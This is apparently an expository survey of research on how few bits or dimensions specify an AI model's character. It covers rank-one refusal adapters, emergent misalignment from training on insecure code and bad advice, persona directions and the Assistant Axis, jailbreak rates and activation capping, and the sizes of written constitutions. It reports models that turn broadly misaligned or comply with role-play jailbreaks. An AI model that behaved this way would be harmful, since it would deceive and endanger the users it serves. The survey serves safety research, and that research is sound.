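If W has d rows and k columns, the thin matrix B has d rows and r columns, and the thin matrix A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. Together, A and B hold r(d + k) numbers, while W holds d × k. Researchers choose the constant α (alpha) to set the strength of the change.

Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, each with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token's activations separately. The MLP has three large matrices. The "gate" and "up" matrices each turn 5,120 numbers into 13,824, and the "down" matrix turns 13,824 back into 5,120. Each matrix contains about 71 million numbers, but a rank-one adapter for it contains only 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944.

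| Rank-one adapters on | Numbers | Size at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One MLP matrix in one layer | 18,944 | 38 kilobytes |
| The up projection in 16 layers | 303,104 | 606 kilobytes |
| The up projection in all 48 layers | 909,312 | 1.8 megabytes |
| All three MLP matrices in all 48 layers | 2,727,936 | 5.5 megabytes |

The MLP matrices themselves hold 10.2 billion numbers and take up about 20 gigabytes.

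### Teaching a model to refuse

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used rank-one adapters to make reasoning models safer. These models write out long chains of working before they answer. Training a model to reason often makes it less safe, so developers usually add safety training afterwards, but this tends to make the model worse at reasoning, a loss researchers call a "safety tax".

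Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned three open reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They trained either all the weights or only rank-one adapters on the MLP matrices. They tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that a safe model should refuse, and used a separate model to judge the replies. They also tested the models on mathematics, science and programming.

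The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning lowered the models' reasoning scores, while the adapters kept them close to the original scores. Some scores fell slightly with the adapters, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's programming scores, but the 7-billion-parameter model improved. Higher ranks didn't help much. In the largest model, rank one gave the best combination of safety and mathematics, and nearly the best combination of safety and science.

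Full fine-tuning had changed the weights in many more directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank, which depends on a matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. These are the strengths with which it acts in its independent directions, from strongest to weakest:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix that acts equally strongly in 50 directions has a stable rank of 50, and one dominated by a single direction has a stable rank close to 1. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the changes from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Since rank-one adapters made the model just as safe, most of those directions can't have been necessary for refusal. The rank of the change from full fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to the smallest change that would work.

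These tests set a fairly low standard of fidelity. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, or harmless requests that look harmful. Their result shows how small a change to the weights can make a model refuse plainly harmful requests, but refusing those is only a small part of having good values.

### Why a higher rank can do damage

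Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified model in which each task is a linear map from inputs to outputs. The weights start out perfect for a base task, which stands for reasoning, and training then fits them to a new task, which stands for refusal. The two tasks use separate sets of input directions, but the inputs for each task contain a little noise in the directions that the task doesn't use.

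With full fine-tuning, the model learns to refuse perfectly but loses its ability to reason. Some of the noise in the refusal data lies along the directions the model uses for reasoning. Because the correct outputs don't depend on this noise, training removes the weights in those directions.

An adapter of rank r can change only r directions, which has two consequences:

refusal error ≥ C × (1 − r / D for refusal)

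reasoning error ≤ about C × (r − r₀) / D for reasoning

C is the error of a model that always outputs zero, D is the stable rank of the map each task needs, and r₀ is the rank of the refusal map. According to the first bound, the adapter can't learn refusal well if its rank is much lower than D for refusal. The second bound applies when r is at least r₀, and it limits how much damage training can do by using spare rank to erase part of the base task.

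Suppose refusal needs rank one and a researcher uses rank four, which leaves three spare directions. The reasoning error is then at most about 3% of C if reasoning has a stable rank of 100, but it could be as much as half of C if the stable rank is 6.

Simulation results were consistent with this. When the new task and the base task both had a stable rank of 1.2, no adapter rank kept both errors low. A narrow range of adapter ranks kept them low when the base task's stable rank was 15.5, and a wide range did when it was 118.5.

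Low-rank adapters no longer gave a good balance between safety and instruction-following performance on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without special reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions involves fewer independent directions than reasoning does, so spare rank does more damage. But this model was also much smaller than the others, and they tested different abilities, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

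### Why 5.5 megabytes is a loose upper bound

Rank-one adapters on all the MLP matrices of the 14-billion-parameter model take up 5.5 megabytes, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that most of them were unnecessary. Adapters on only the up projections, which take up 1.8 megabytes, often did as well, and did better on programming. Restricting these to layers 17 to 32 reduced the size to 606 kilobytes. They did as well as adapters on all layers in mathematics and science, and only slightly worse in programming. Adapters on only the early or late layers did less well.

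The 303,104 parameters take up 606 kilobytes of storage, but the behaviour probably depends on far less information. Donoway and colleagues measured a threshold of 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for existing abilities. At that rate, the parameters would carry between about 400 bytes and 4 kilobytes. This is only an illustration, because the threshold comes from different tasks.

Storing an adapter exactly also wastes bits on choices that don't affect behaviour. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves their product unchanged. A program could avoid this waste by storing compressed training examples instead, or by making many matrices share the same few numbers, as in the 13-parameter experiments on mathematics. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't try either method for refusal.

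### Low-rank training on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the rank of an update affects emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code, using either a rank-32 adapter or full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same examples, prompt format and starting weights. They then asked the trained models Betley and colleagues' eight questions and measured the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

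The instruction-trained model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after adapter training, but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the pretrained version, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%. The difference held across four training runs with different random seeds. Full fine-tuning still produced little misalignment when the learning rate and the number of passes through the data were changed.

They also trained adapters of different ranks:

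| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Models with higher-rank adapters often answered ordinary questions with code, which lowered the misalignment rate among all answers because code answers rarely count as misaligned. The rate among prose answers alone also fell as the rank rose. Insecure code became more common overall with higher rank, though unevenly.

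Each row comes from a single training run, and the rank-32 rate of 5.1% differs from the 3.4% in the main experiment, so small differences between rows mean little. The pattern also depends on model size. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank.

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, had already tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B. Misalignment was highest at about rank 50 and lower on either side. Drake and Eberstadt also found that misalignment declined at high ranks, but they found the most at rank one. Cundy's misalignment rates were only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions.

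### Adding and removing the misaligned direction

Drake and Eberstadt looked for what had changed inside the models by averaging the activations over misaligned answers and subtracting the average over aligned answers. The resulting direction already distinguished the two kinds of answers in the pretrained model.

They then measured the cosine of the angle between this direction and the average shift in activations that each kind of fine-tuning had caused. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The cosine was +0.17 for rank one, +0.11 for rank 32, +0.05 for rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on secure code also produced a slightly negative cosine, so the negative value comes more from the method than from insecure code. The positive shift appeared only with adapters trained on insecure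 code.

These comparisons don't show that the direction causes misalignment, so Drake and Eberstadt also took the direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction of the same length. The average covers three training runs, because a fourth produced too few misaligned answers to calculate a direction. The effect is small, but the vector takes up only 10 kilobytes.

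The opposite test required a model that was misaligned more often, so the researchers used one they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers about 21% of the time. Removing its misaligned direction from the activations in some of the later layers cut the rate to about 10%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing the misaligned direction from every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

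The direction from the insecure-code model didn't work as a substitute for the medical direction. The cosine between the two was 0.27 after correction for the uneven spread of activations. Directions from separate insecure-code runs had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. The two kinds of training seem to strengthen related but not identical characters.

Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent misalignment by pushing a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. The push raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%, and the result held in all three training runs. Pushing the model in random directions gave rates of only 15% to 19%.

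Their explanation is that the model still had to learn to give the harmful answers, so training changed the weights more strongly in the misaligned direction to overcome the push. A related method worked better for insecure code. They removed the direction completely from the later layers while training a rank-32 adapter, then tested the model without this restriction. Of the coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead.

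### Why a small update can have a broad effect

To learn to write insecure code while behaving normally in every other situation, a model must separate programming requests from everything else and change only how it answers them. Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a mechanism for this. The pretrained model already contains a malicious character who would write such code, so strengthening that character is an easier way to reduce the training error, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build a separate mechanism without strengthening the character. Cundy proposed a similar explanation and compared the low-rank solution to method acting.

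Selecting the malicious character may therefore take fewer bits than describing the narrow habit, because the description has to specify when to write flawed code and when not to.

To test this account, Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training error changed when they pushed activations towards the misaligned direction. Before fine-tuning, the push reduced the error on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004, so the push no longer helped the model write insecure code. This fits their explanation, but the slope for secure code before fine-tuning was −0.37, so much of the initial benefit wasn't specific to insecure code.

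They also checked whether full fine-tuning avoids misalignment simply because it makes a larger change. They penalised large changes to the weights, and misalignment stayed at about 1% or below, even with a penalty strong enough to stop the model learning to write insecure code. How the change was spread across directions seemed to matter more than its total size. The misalignment rate never exceeded 0.75% at the points they checked during full fine-tuning, so the model did not become misaligned and then recover.

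The account may not apply to other models. Wang found that full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that GPT-4o represents insecure code as closer to the malicious character, but they couldn't measure this. Google's Gemma-2-27B learned to write more insecure code but showed only a small rise in misaligned answers, which could be due to chance.

### Openly harmful training data

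Training more of the weights doesn't prevent misalignment when the training examples are openly harmful. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on three kinds of bad advice. About 22% of answers were misaligned after medical advice, 14% after financial advice and 6% after advice about extreme sports. The sports advice was the most explicitly harmful, so how harmful the examples look doesn't explain the differences. They propose that learning to give bad advice can lead directly to broad misalignment, even when enough weights are being trained to learn a narrow solution.

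Very small adapters can also produce misalignment when trained on this kind of data. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) studies emergent misalignment using a set-up released by Turner and colleagues, with a rank-one adapter on a single down projection in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The adapter has 18,944 numbers and takes up 38 kilobytes. It was trained on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary conversations. Both a single rank-one adapter and full fine-tuning can produce misalignment from openly harmful advice, so rank seems to matter little for whether it occurs.

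Rank may still affect how much misalignment appears. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that misalignment rose steadily with adapter rank in models that process both images and text. Zhang and colleagues usually found more misalignment as the error on the training data fell. Their main example was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on risky financial advice. In Cundy's results for insecure code, however, higher ranks kept reducing the error on the code, while misalignment eventually declined.

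The set-ups differ in several ways besides the data:

- **Model:** The rank-one medical experiment used a 14-billion-parameter model. Drake and Eberstadt found that rank affected misalignment from insecure code only in the 32-billion-parameter version.
- **Position:** The medical adapter changed one matrix, while Drake and Eberstadt's main adapter changed all the linear layers.
- **Strength:** The medical experiment set α to 512 for its rank-one adapter, which multiplied BA by 512. Drake and Eberstadt used an α of 64 at rank 32 and a variant of the method that divides α by the square root of r, so their multiplier was about 11.

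*An Emergent Mirage* also changed several settings at once when it compared ranks on risky financial advice. Its rank-one adapter had four times the α and twice the learning rate of its rank-32 adapters. To isolate the effect of rank, researchers would have to train the same model on both insecure code and bad advice, and match the strength of the updates at every rank.

Other research has found that even narrow or apparently harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

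### Personality adapters

Researchers can also use adapters to adjust a character one trait at a time. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trained adapters to strengthen or weaken five personality traits that psychologists use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The experiments covered six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

Each adapter works like a dial. If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the weight changes from two adapters, researchers can combine them as

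W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

Increasing s₁ generally strengthens the first adapter's effect, and a negative value reverses it. Combining adapters roughly added together their effects on personality. Moderate settings largely preserved the models' scores on tests of ability. The main adapters had rank 64, but the method still worked at rank one.

Given an adapter for each of the five traits, specifying a mixture takes 40 bits, with eight bits for each adapter's strength. The adapters themselves take far more space.

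Each adapter affected the trait it targeted most, but also changed others. Even a control adapter meant to leave all five traits unchanged affected how often a Llama model wrongly apologised after a user challenged a correct answer. The effect was almost as large as that of the adapter for greater agreeableness.

Changing a model's personality also changed which requests it refused. Making the Llama model less agreeable made it comply with more harmful requests. Making it more agreeable helped it resist jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests. Increasing both agreeableness and conscientiousness made it comply with fewer jailbreaks while refusing few extra harmless requests.

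## How many dimensions does a character occupy inside a model?

When language models play hundreds of different characters, a few directions account for most of the variation in their activations between characters. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19, depending on the model. Their method finds the directions that best separate the characters, whereas personality adapters adjust five traits that psychologists chose in advance. These counts apply to one list of characters and one cut-off for "most of the variation", and another method has produced counts above 200.

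### From role-play to directions

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed the same steps for each:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, with help from another language model.
2. They combined five system prompts for each role with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each role therefore produced 1,200 answers.
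3. A separate model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all, and they discarded the answers that didn't play it.
4. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over every token of the remaining answers. The average is the role's vector. Full and partial performances had separate averages, so each model ended up with between 377 and 463 vectors.
5. They subtracted the mean of all the vectors from each one, which removed whatever the roles had in common.
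6. They calculated the principal components of the results.

The activations for a single answer depend heavily on its topic. Every role answers the same questions, so comparing the roles' average activations cancels out most of the topic's effect.

The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most. The second is the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Towns along a straight valley, for example, each have three coordinates, but distance along the valley accounts for nearly all the differences between them. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along successive components, and there are n components in all, then

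share explained by the first k = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

Reaching 70% took 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. Llama's activations have 8,192 numbers per token, so 19 is a small fraction of the available dimensions.

### The Assistant Axis

The first component had nearly the same meaning in all three models. It ran from roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant to roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan. The ordinary Assistant was very close to the evaluator end, but it was nearer the middle on the next nine components. The later components differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective minds, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles.

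Lu and colleagues call the steering vector described in the first section the Assistant Axis. It runs from the other roles towards the ordinary Assistant, in roughly the same direction as the first component. To test its effects, they gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked each model who it was. Qwen, playing a debugger, normally answered that it was a language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, theatrical prose.

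Steering towards the Assistant made the models harder to jailbreak. The jailbreaks in this test told the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request, and they worked 65% to 89% of the time without steering. However, constant steering also changes replies that need no correction. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation list h only when its position along the axis falls below a floor τ (tau):

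new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and h·v is the position of h along it. If the floor is 2 and the position is −3, the formula adds 5v, which moves the position up to 2. If the position is already 4, nothing changes. Capping at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

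The axis measures how far a character is from the Assistant, not its values. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Across all the roles, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers, between 0.39 and 0.52.

A model's position also moves during a conversation. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code but drifted away when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Coordinates therefore describe a character at one moment, and keeping a model at those coordinates requires an additional measure, such as a cap.

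### Nineteen coordinates in bits

Suppose two people have copies of Llama and have agreed on the 19 directions. One of them can specify a character by sending 19 coordinates at eight bits each, or 152 bits. If the other person doesn't have the directions, the sender must also supply those, which takes about 311 kilobytes for 19 lists of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each.

A program could recompute the directions instead. The table gives rough sizes for the program's parts, assuming 15 bits to pick each role name from a dictionary, 20 tokens per system prompt, 15 tokens per question and two bits per token.

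| What the sender supplies | Size |
|---|---|
| The position of one role in an agreed list of 275 | 9 bits |
| 19 coordinates | 152 bits |
| The 275 role names | about 500 bytes |
| All the system prompts and questions | about 8 kilobytes |
| The 19 directions themselves | 311 kilobytes |

The program would also need code to generate the answers and average the activations. If the model wrote its own prompts and judged its own answers, the role names and the code might be enough, though the directions would be slightly different. The program would have to generate 330,000 answers, but running time doesn't count toward description length.

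Nine bits are enough to specify a role already on the list, and the receiver can then prompt the model to play it. The coordinates are useful for mixtures of roles and for characters that have no name.

These 152 bits specify a role only roughly. The 19 components leave out 30% of the variance, so the position rebuilt from them is typically off by √0.3, or about 55%, of a typical role's distance from the average. The missing variance could matter a great deal for values. For instance, if only two of the 275 roles would blackmail someone, a direction that separates those two from the rest would account for very little of the total variance, and the 19 components could easily omit it.

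Counting dimensions can also make an intervention look smaller than it is. Activation capping uses a single axis, but the researchers calculated it separately for each layer, and the resulting 16 vectors for Llama take up about 262 kilobytes.

### Traits instead of roles

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as calm, flippant and bitter. They prompted each model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and subtracted one average from the other. Four components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven did in Llama.

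In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, a separate group, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern with a different list. They used 385 scales from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters between two poles, such as joyful and miserable. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to everyday situations as a character at each pole, then subtracted the average activations for one pole from those for the other. The first two principal components of the 385 resulting vectors explained 59% of the variance (37% and 22%), and the third explained less than 10%.

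The first component mostly separated knowledgeable and precise characters from ignorant and vague ones, and the second separated warm characters from cold ones. Psychologists found much the same two dimensions in 1968, when they asked people which personality traits go together. Geng and colleagues also compared the model with the quiz data. For every pair of scales, they measured how similar the model's two vectors were and how closely the volunteers' two sets of ratings agreed. The two measures correlated at 0.77 across all pairs, and at 0.71 with pairs of near-synonyms removed.

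This is good evidence that the model learned how people's impressions of personality relate to each other. But an impression leaves out most of what someone values. Two people can seem warm and competent and still disagree about euthanasia, eating meat or what they owe their parents.

In the same study, the researchers fed the model quotations from 256 characters it hadn't played in the first experiment and used the vectors to estimate each character's personality. The typical correlation with the volunteers' ratings was 0.33. The estimates went wrong when a character's way of speaking didn't match their conduct. For example, Little John's blunt lines made him look cold and selfish, although the volunteers rated him a warm companion. The study covers only one model, and Geng and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether the model uses this structure when it acts.

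### Directions that pretraining supplies

Gemma 2 27B is available both as a pretrained model and as a finished assistant, so Lu and colleagues could compare the two. The pretrained model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the finished model's, and the vectors for individual roles were nearly identical. But the researchers gave the pretrained model the finished model's answers to read. The comparison therefore shows that pretraining is enough for a model to represent the differences between these characters, but not that the pretrained model would play them the same way.

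Steering provides more direct evidence. The researchers added the Assistant Axis from a finished model to its pretrained version, then had the pretrained version complete sentences beginning "My job is to". The completions described more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) did the reverse, adding trait directions from early versions of Olmo 3 to the finished model. Directions extracted after about 0.22% of pretraining could already change the finished model's behaviour, but the timing varied by trait. The direction for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

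If pretraining supplies the directions, a conditional description gets them for free, which is why a short program can recover them.

### Why other methods give other counts

The list of roles limits how many components can be found. Once the mean is subtracted, a set of n vectors can have at most n − 1 components, however many dimensions the model uses. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) studied eight personas that appear in models' written reasoning, and found that in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct they differed along the equivalent of about 3.7 equally important directions, out of a possible maximum of eight. A list with more kinds of villain, or more religious traditions, might reveal components that the 275 roles don't. A cut-off of 90% instead of 70% would also raise the count.

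Another limitation is that the roles came from prompts, and the experiment with historical figures showed that a prompt can give a model a character's name without much of the character's worldview. Some of the variation between a pirate and a consultant is also likely to be vocabulary and tone.

When Lu and colleagues measured activations on 18,777 replies from a collection of real chats, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. They suggest the rest reflects the content and grammar of the replies. That is plausible, but some of it could also reflect values, such as how much weight the model gives to one person's interests in a particular dispute. They also expect that some of the Assistant's character is in the weights but doesn't show up in the activations, or takes a form that linear directions can't capture.

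Averaging reduces each role to a single point, even if the model represents the role in a more complicated way. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) look for several directions per persona instead. They train a simple classifier to tell whether a prompt contains a persona instruction, remove the direction it relies on, and repeat with a new classifier until one does no better than chance. In Llama 3 8B, adjusting all the directions changed how strongly the model expressed an Indian cultural persona by 79% to 93%, while a single averaged direction had almost no effect. For refusal, which is closer to a value, the averaged direction did better, reducing the refusal score by 22% compared with 4% for the larger set. The classifiers also saw the persona instruction itself, so some of the directions may represent its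 wording.

A sparse autoencoder gives much higher counts. This is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) applied one with about 65,000 features to Gemma 3 4B. They compared the ordinary Assistant, four role-play characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and story writing. They filtered out features that were rare, active everywhere or tied to the wording of a prompt, and kept those with a consistent effect on the text. This left 108 features at an early layer, 225 at a middle layer and 196 at a late one.

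Averages for six settings could have had at most five principal components, so the two methods clearly count different things. The dictionary's directions can overlap, and stricter filters would have left fewer of them. Still, the features help explain how a role-play character is built. Danilov and colleagues found that the four characters kept many of the features associated with the Assistant and added others for style and subject matter, while characters in stories lacked that shared core. A short description of a role-play character may therefore be the Assistant plus a list of changes.

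### Four components for preference training

Preference training adjusts a model towards answers that people rate more highly. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) examines how many directions in a model's activations account for this effect. Chaudhury ran Llama-3.2-1B and its post-trained version on the same 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then replaced one layer's activations in the pretrained model with those from the post-trained one. The pretrained model then favoured the preferred answers more strongly. Keeping only the four main components of the replacement activations had almost the same effect, with a score of 161.6 compared with 160.3 for the full set.

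This result is weak evidence that values are four-dimensional. It comes from one small model and 80 pairs. Chaudhury gives the four components' share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. He calculated the components from the post-trained model's activations instead of from the difference between the two models' activations, so they may not be specific to what preference training changed. Even if they are, choosing the better of two written answers is a much easier test than behaving well in an unfamiliar situation.

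### Persona-model collapse

Specifying a character by its coordinates assumes that the directions stay the same when the character changes. On the persona selection account, training on insecure code moves the Assistant towards a malicious character and could leave the other characters intact. Costa and Vicente propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that harmful training also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart.

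They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 short descriptions of people and recorded its activations after each one. They did this for the original model, a version trained on insecure code and a version trained on secure code. To estimate how many directions separated the personas, they used the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. If one direction has a variance of 97 and the other three have 1 each, the ratio is about 1.06. Moving every persona by the same amount in the same direction doesn't change the ratio, so a drop means the personas' positions relative to each other have changed.

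At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original. Training on secure code lowered it about a third as much, so the two trained models differed by about seven percentage points. Averaged over all 94 layers, they differed by only half a point. The change in the last layers is suggestive at most, because there was only one training run for each kind of code.

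The behavioural evidence is stronger. Costa and Vicente had four models answer a questionnaire about moral judgements while playing 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The original GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. After insecure-code training, the models also gave less consistent answers when the researchers repeated a question to the same persona, but most of that effect appeared after secure-code training too. Harmful training may therefore make characters cruder as well as changing which one the model plays by default. If so, coordinates measured before training may not mean quite the same thing afterwards.

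### The thousand-dimension proposal

In Resolution's essay on the subject, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving propose that about a thousand dimensions might describe how the different parts of a model's behaviour vary together. They present this as a hope and don't derive the number from a measurement.

Africa and Irving start from the size of current models. Nobody understands alignment well enough to choose a trillion weights correctly, so the task would be hopeless if every weight mattered separately. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning suggest that behaviours are linked, because training on one changes many others. In the most convenient case, all behaviours would vary along a single dimension from good to evil, and developers would only have to set one number. Africa and Irving reject this as too simple for people or for models, and hope for something between one dimension and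 a trillion.

The figure of a thousand dimensions was chosen partly because researchers could work with it. A theory with a thousand dimensions, plus another thousand in case bad behaviour moves into unmeasured directions, would have about 2,000 equations, which ordinary software can solve. Developers might also get by with fewer, less accurate training examples if they only had to find the right point in such a space.

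A thousand coordinates take one kilobyte at eight bits each. Storing a thousand directions for a model as wide as Llama 3.3 70B would take about 16 megabytes, unless a short program could recompute them.

The existing counts can't confirm or rule out the proposal. The Llama analysis used only 377 role vectors, so it couldn't have found more than 376 dimensions, and even the experiment with 1,000 personas couldn't have found more than 999. To test the proposal, researchers would need several thousand varied characters and would have to check whether the smaller components affect the model's choices.

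The number of dimensions may also grow with model size. A reader of the essay points out that most research on personas uses small models, and that a low-dimensional structure might not hold in larger ones. The largest of the three models in the role experiment needed the most components, but the three come from different developers, so size may not be the reason. Africa and Irving themselves expect the structure to change. Pretraining teaches a model the ways in which human authors differ, and they argue that a superintelligent system can't occupy the same space.

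## How long is a written description of a character, and does it suffice?

Activation directions are hard for people to read or argue about, so developers specify the character they want in words. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, the constitution is 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

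### From words to bytes

English has roughly four tokens for every three words, so the constitution has about 27,000 tokens. If a language model can encode the text at two bits per token, it takes about 53,000 bits, or 6.7 kilobytes. That is less than the 10 kilobytes of a single steering vector for the larger Olmo 3. The uncompressed text takes about 120 kilobytes, and an ordinary zip program might reduce it to 40.

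The rate of two bits per token is an assumption, and at four bits the text would take 13 kilobytes. The size also depends on which model encodes the text. Anthropic published the text in January 2026, so a model pretrained on later web pages may have memorised parts of it and could encode those parts in very few bits. A fair measurement requires a model whose pretraining data was collected before the text was published.

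OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) outlines how the company wants its models to behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a formal framework for model behaviour. At two bits per token, such a document takes about 3.3 kilobytes per 10,000 words, so even a 50,000-word specification would fit into 17 kilobytes. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement where instructions run out, which suggests that a more capable model can work from a less detailed text.

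Much shorter texts can also change a model. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers using written principles. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) cites Kundu and colleagues (2023) as showing that this method can shape behaviour with a single principle as general as "do what's best for humanity". The constitutions in *Open Character Training* have about ten sentences each.

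| Text | Approximate words | At 2 bits per token | At 4 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single principle | 5 | 13 bits | 27 bits |
| Ten-sentence constitution | 200 | 67 bytes | 133 bytes |
| Anthropic's constitution | 20,000 | 6.7 kilobytes | 13 kilobytes |

The higher rate is more realistic for the two short texts, because a model has little earlier text from which to predict each word.

The single principle leaves almost every hard case to the model. If a user asks about the lethal dose of a common medicine, for example, the model has to decide whether answering is better for humanity. A longer text can settle more of these cases in advance.

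### What the reader has to supply

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names Claude as its primary audience. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, because human text played such a large part in its training. Like Frankena's list, the document can therefore use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" without defining them.

The combined length of the compressed text and the training program is an upper bound on conditional description length only if the trained model reaches the required fidelity. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. Where it doesn't, a full description would also need corrections of unknown length.

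Short descriptions also tend to produce stereotypes. A model playing "a gruff but kind sea captain" must fill in everything else, most likely with details that most such captains share in its training text. If 1,000 different captains fit the description equally well, picking out a particular one takes about ten more bits. A full story supplies those bits through events. When the captain sails back into a storm to rescue a sailor who robbed him, readers learn something about his priorities that they couldn't have learned from "gruff but kind". Similarly, two "honest and caring" assistants could still disagree about whether to volunteer bad news to a frightened patient.

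### Training a character from ten sentences

Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. Each is a list of first-person statements. The humorous persona's list, for instance, includes a willingness to tease people gently as long as it stays respectful. The researchers started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B that had already been through post-training, and trained them in two stages:

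1. In the first stage, called distillation, another model (GLM 4.5 Air) acts as a teacher. It answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student model answers the same prompts without it. Training then makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers and less likely to give its own.
2. In the second stage, called introspection, the student writes 10,000 replies to ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Training on these 12,000 texts reinforces the character and adds details that the constitution doesn't contain. One Llama model with the nonchalant persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

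The second stage adds very little to the description length, because a program needs only the ten prompts and some code to regenerate the texts. The first stage adds more than it seems to, because a program given only the student would also have to contain the teacher's answers or the teacher itself. The figure of roughly 100 bytes for a ten-sentence constitution therefore doesn't count either model, the training prompts or the code. Maiya and colleagues also revised the constitutions after testing early models, and the length of the final text doesn't reflect that work.

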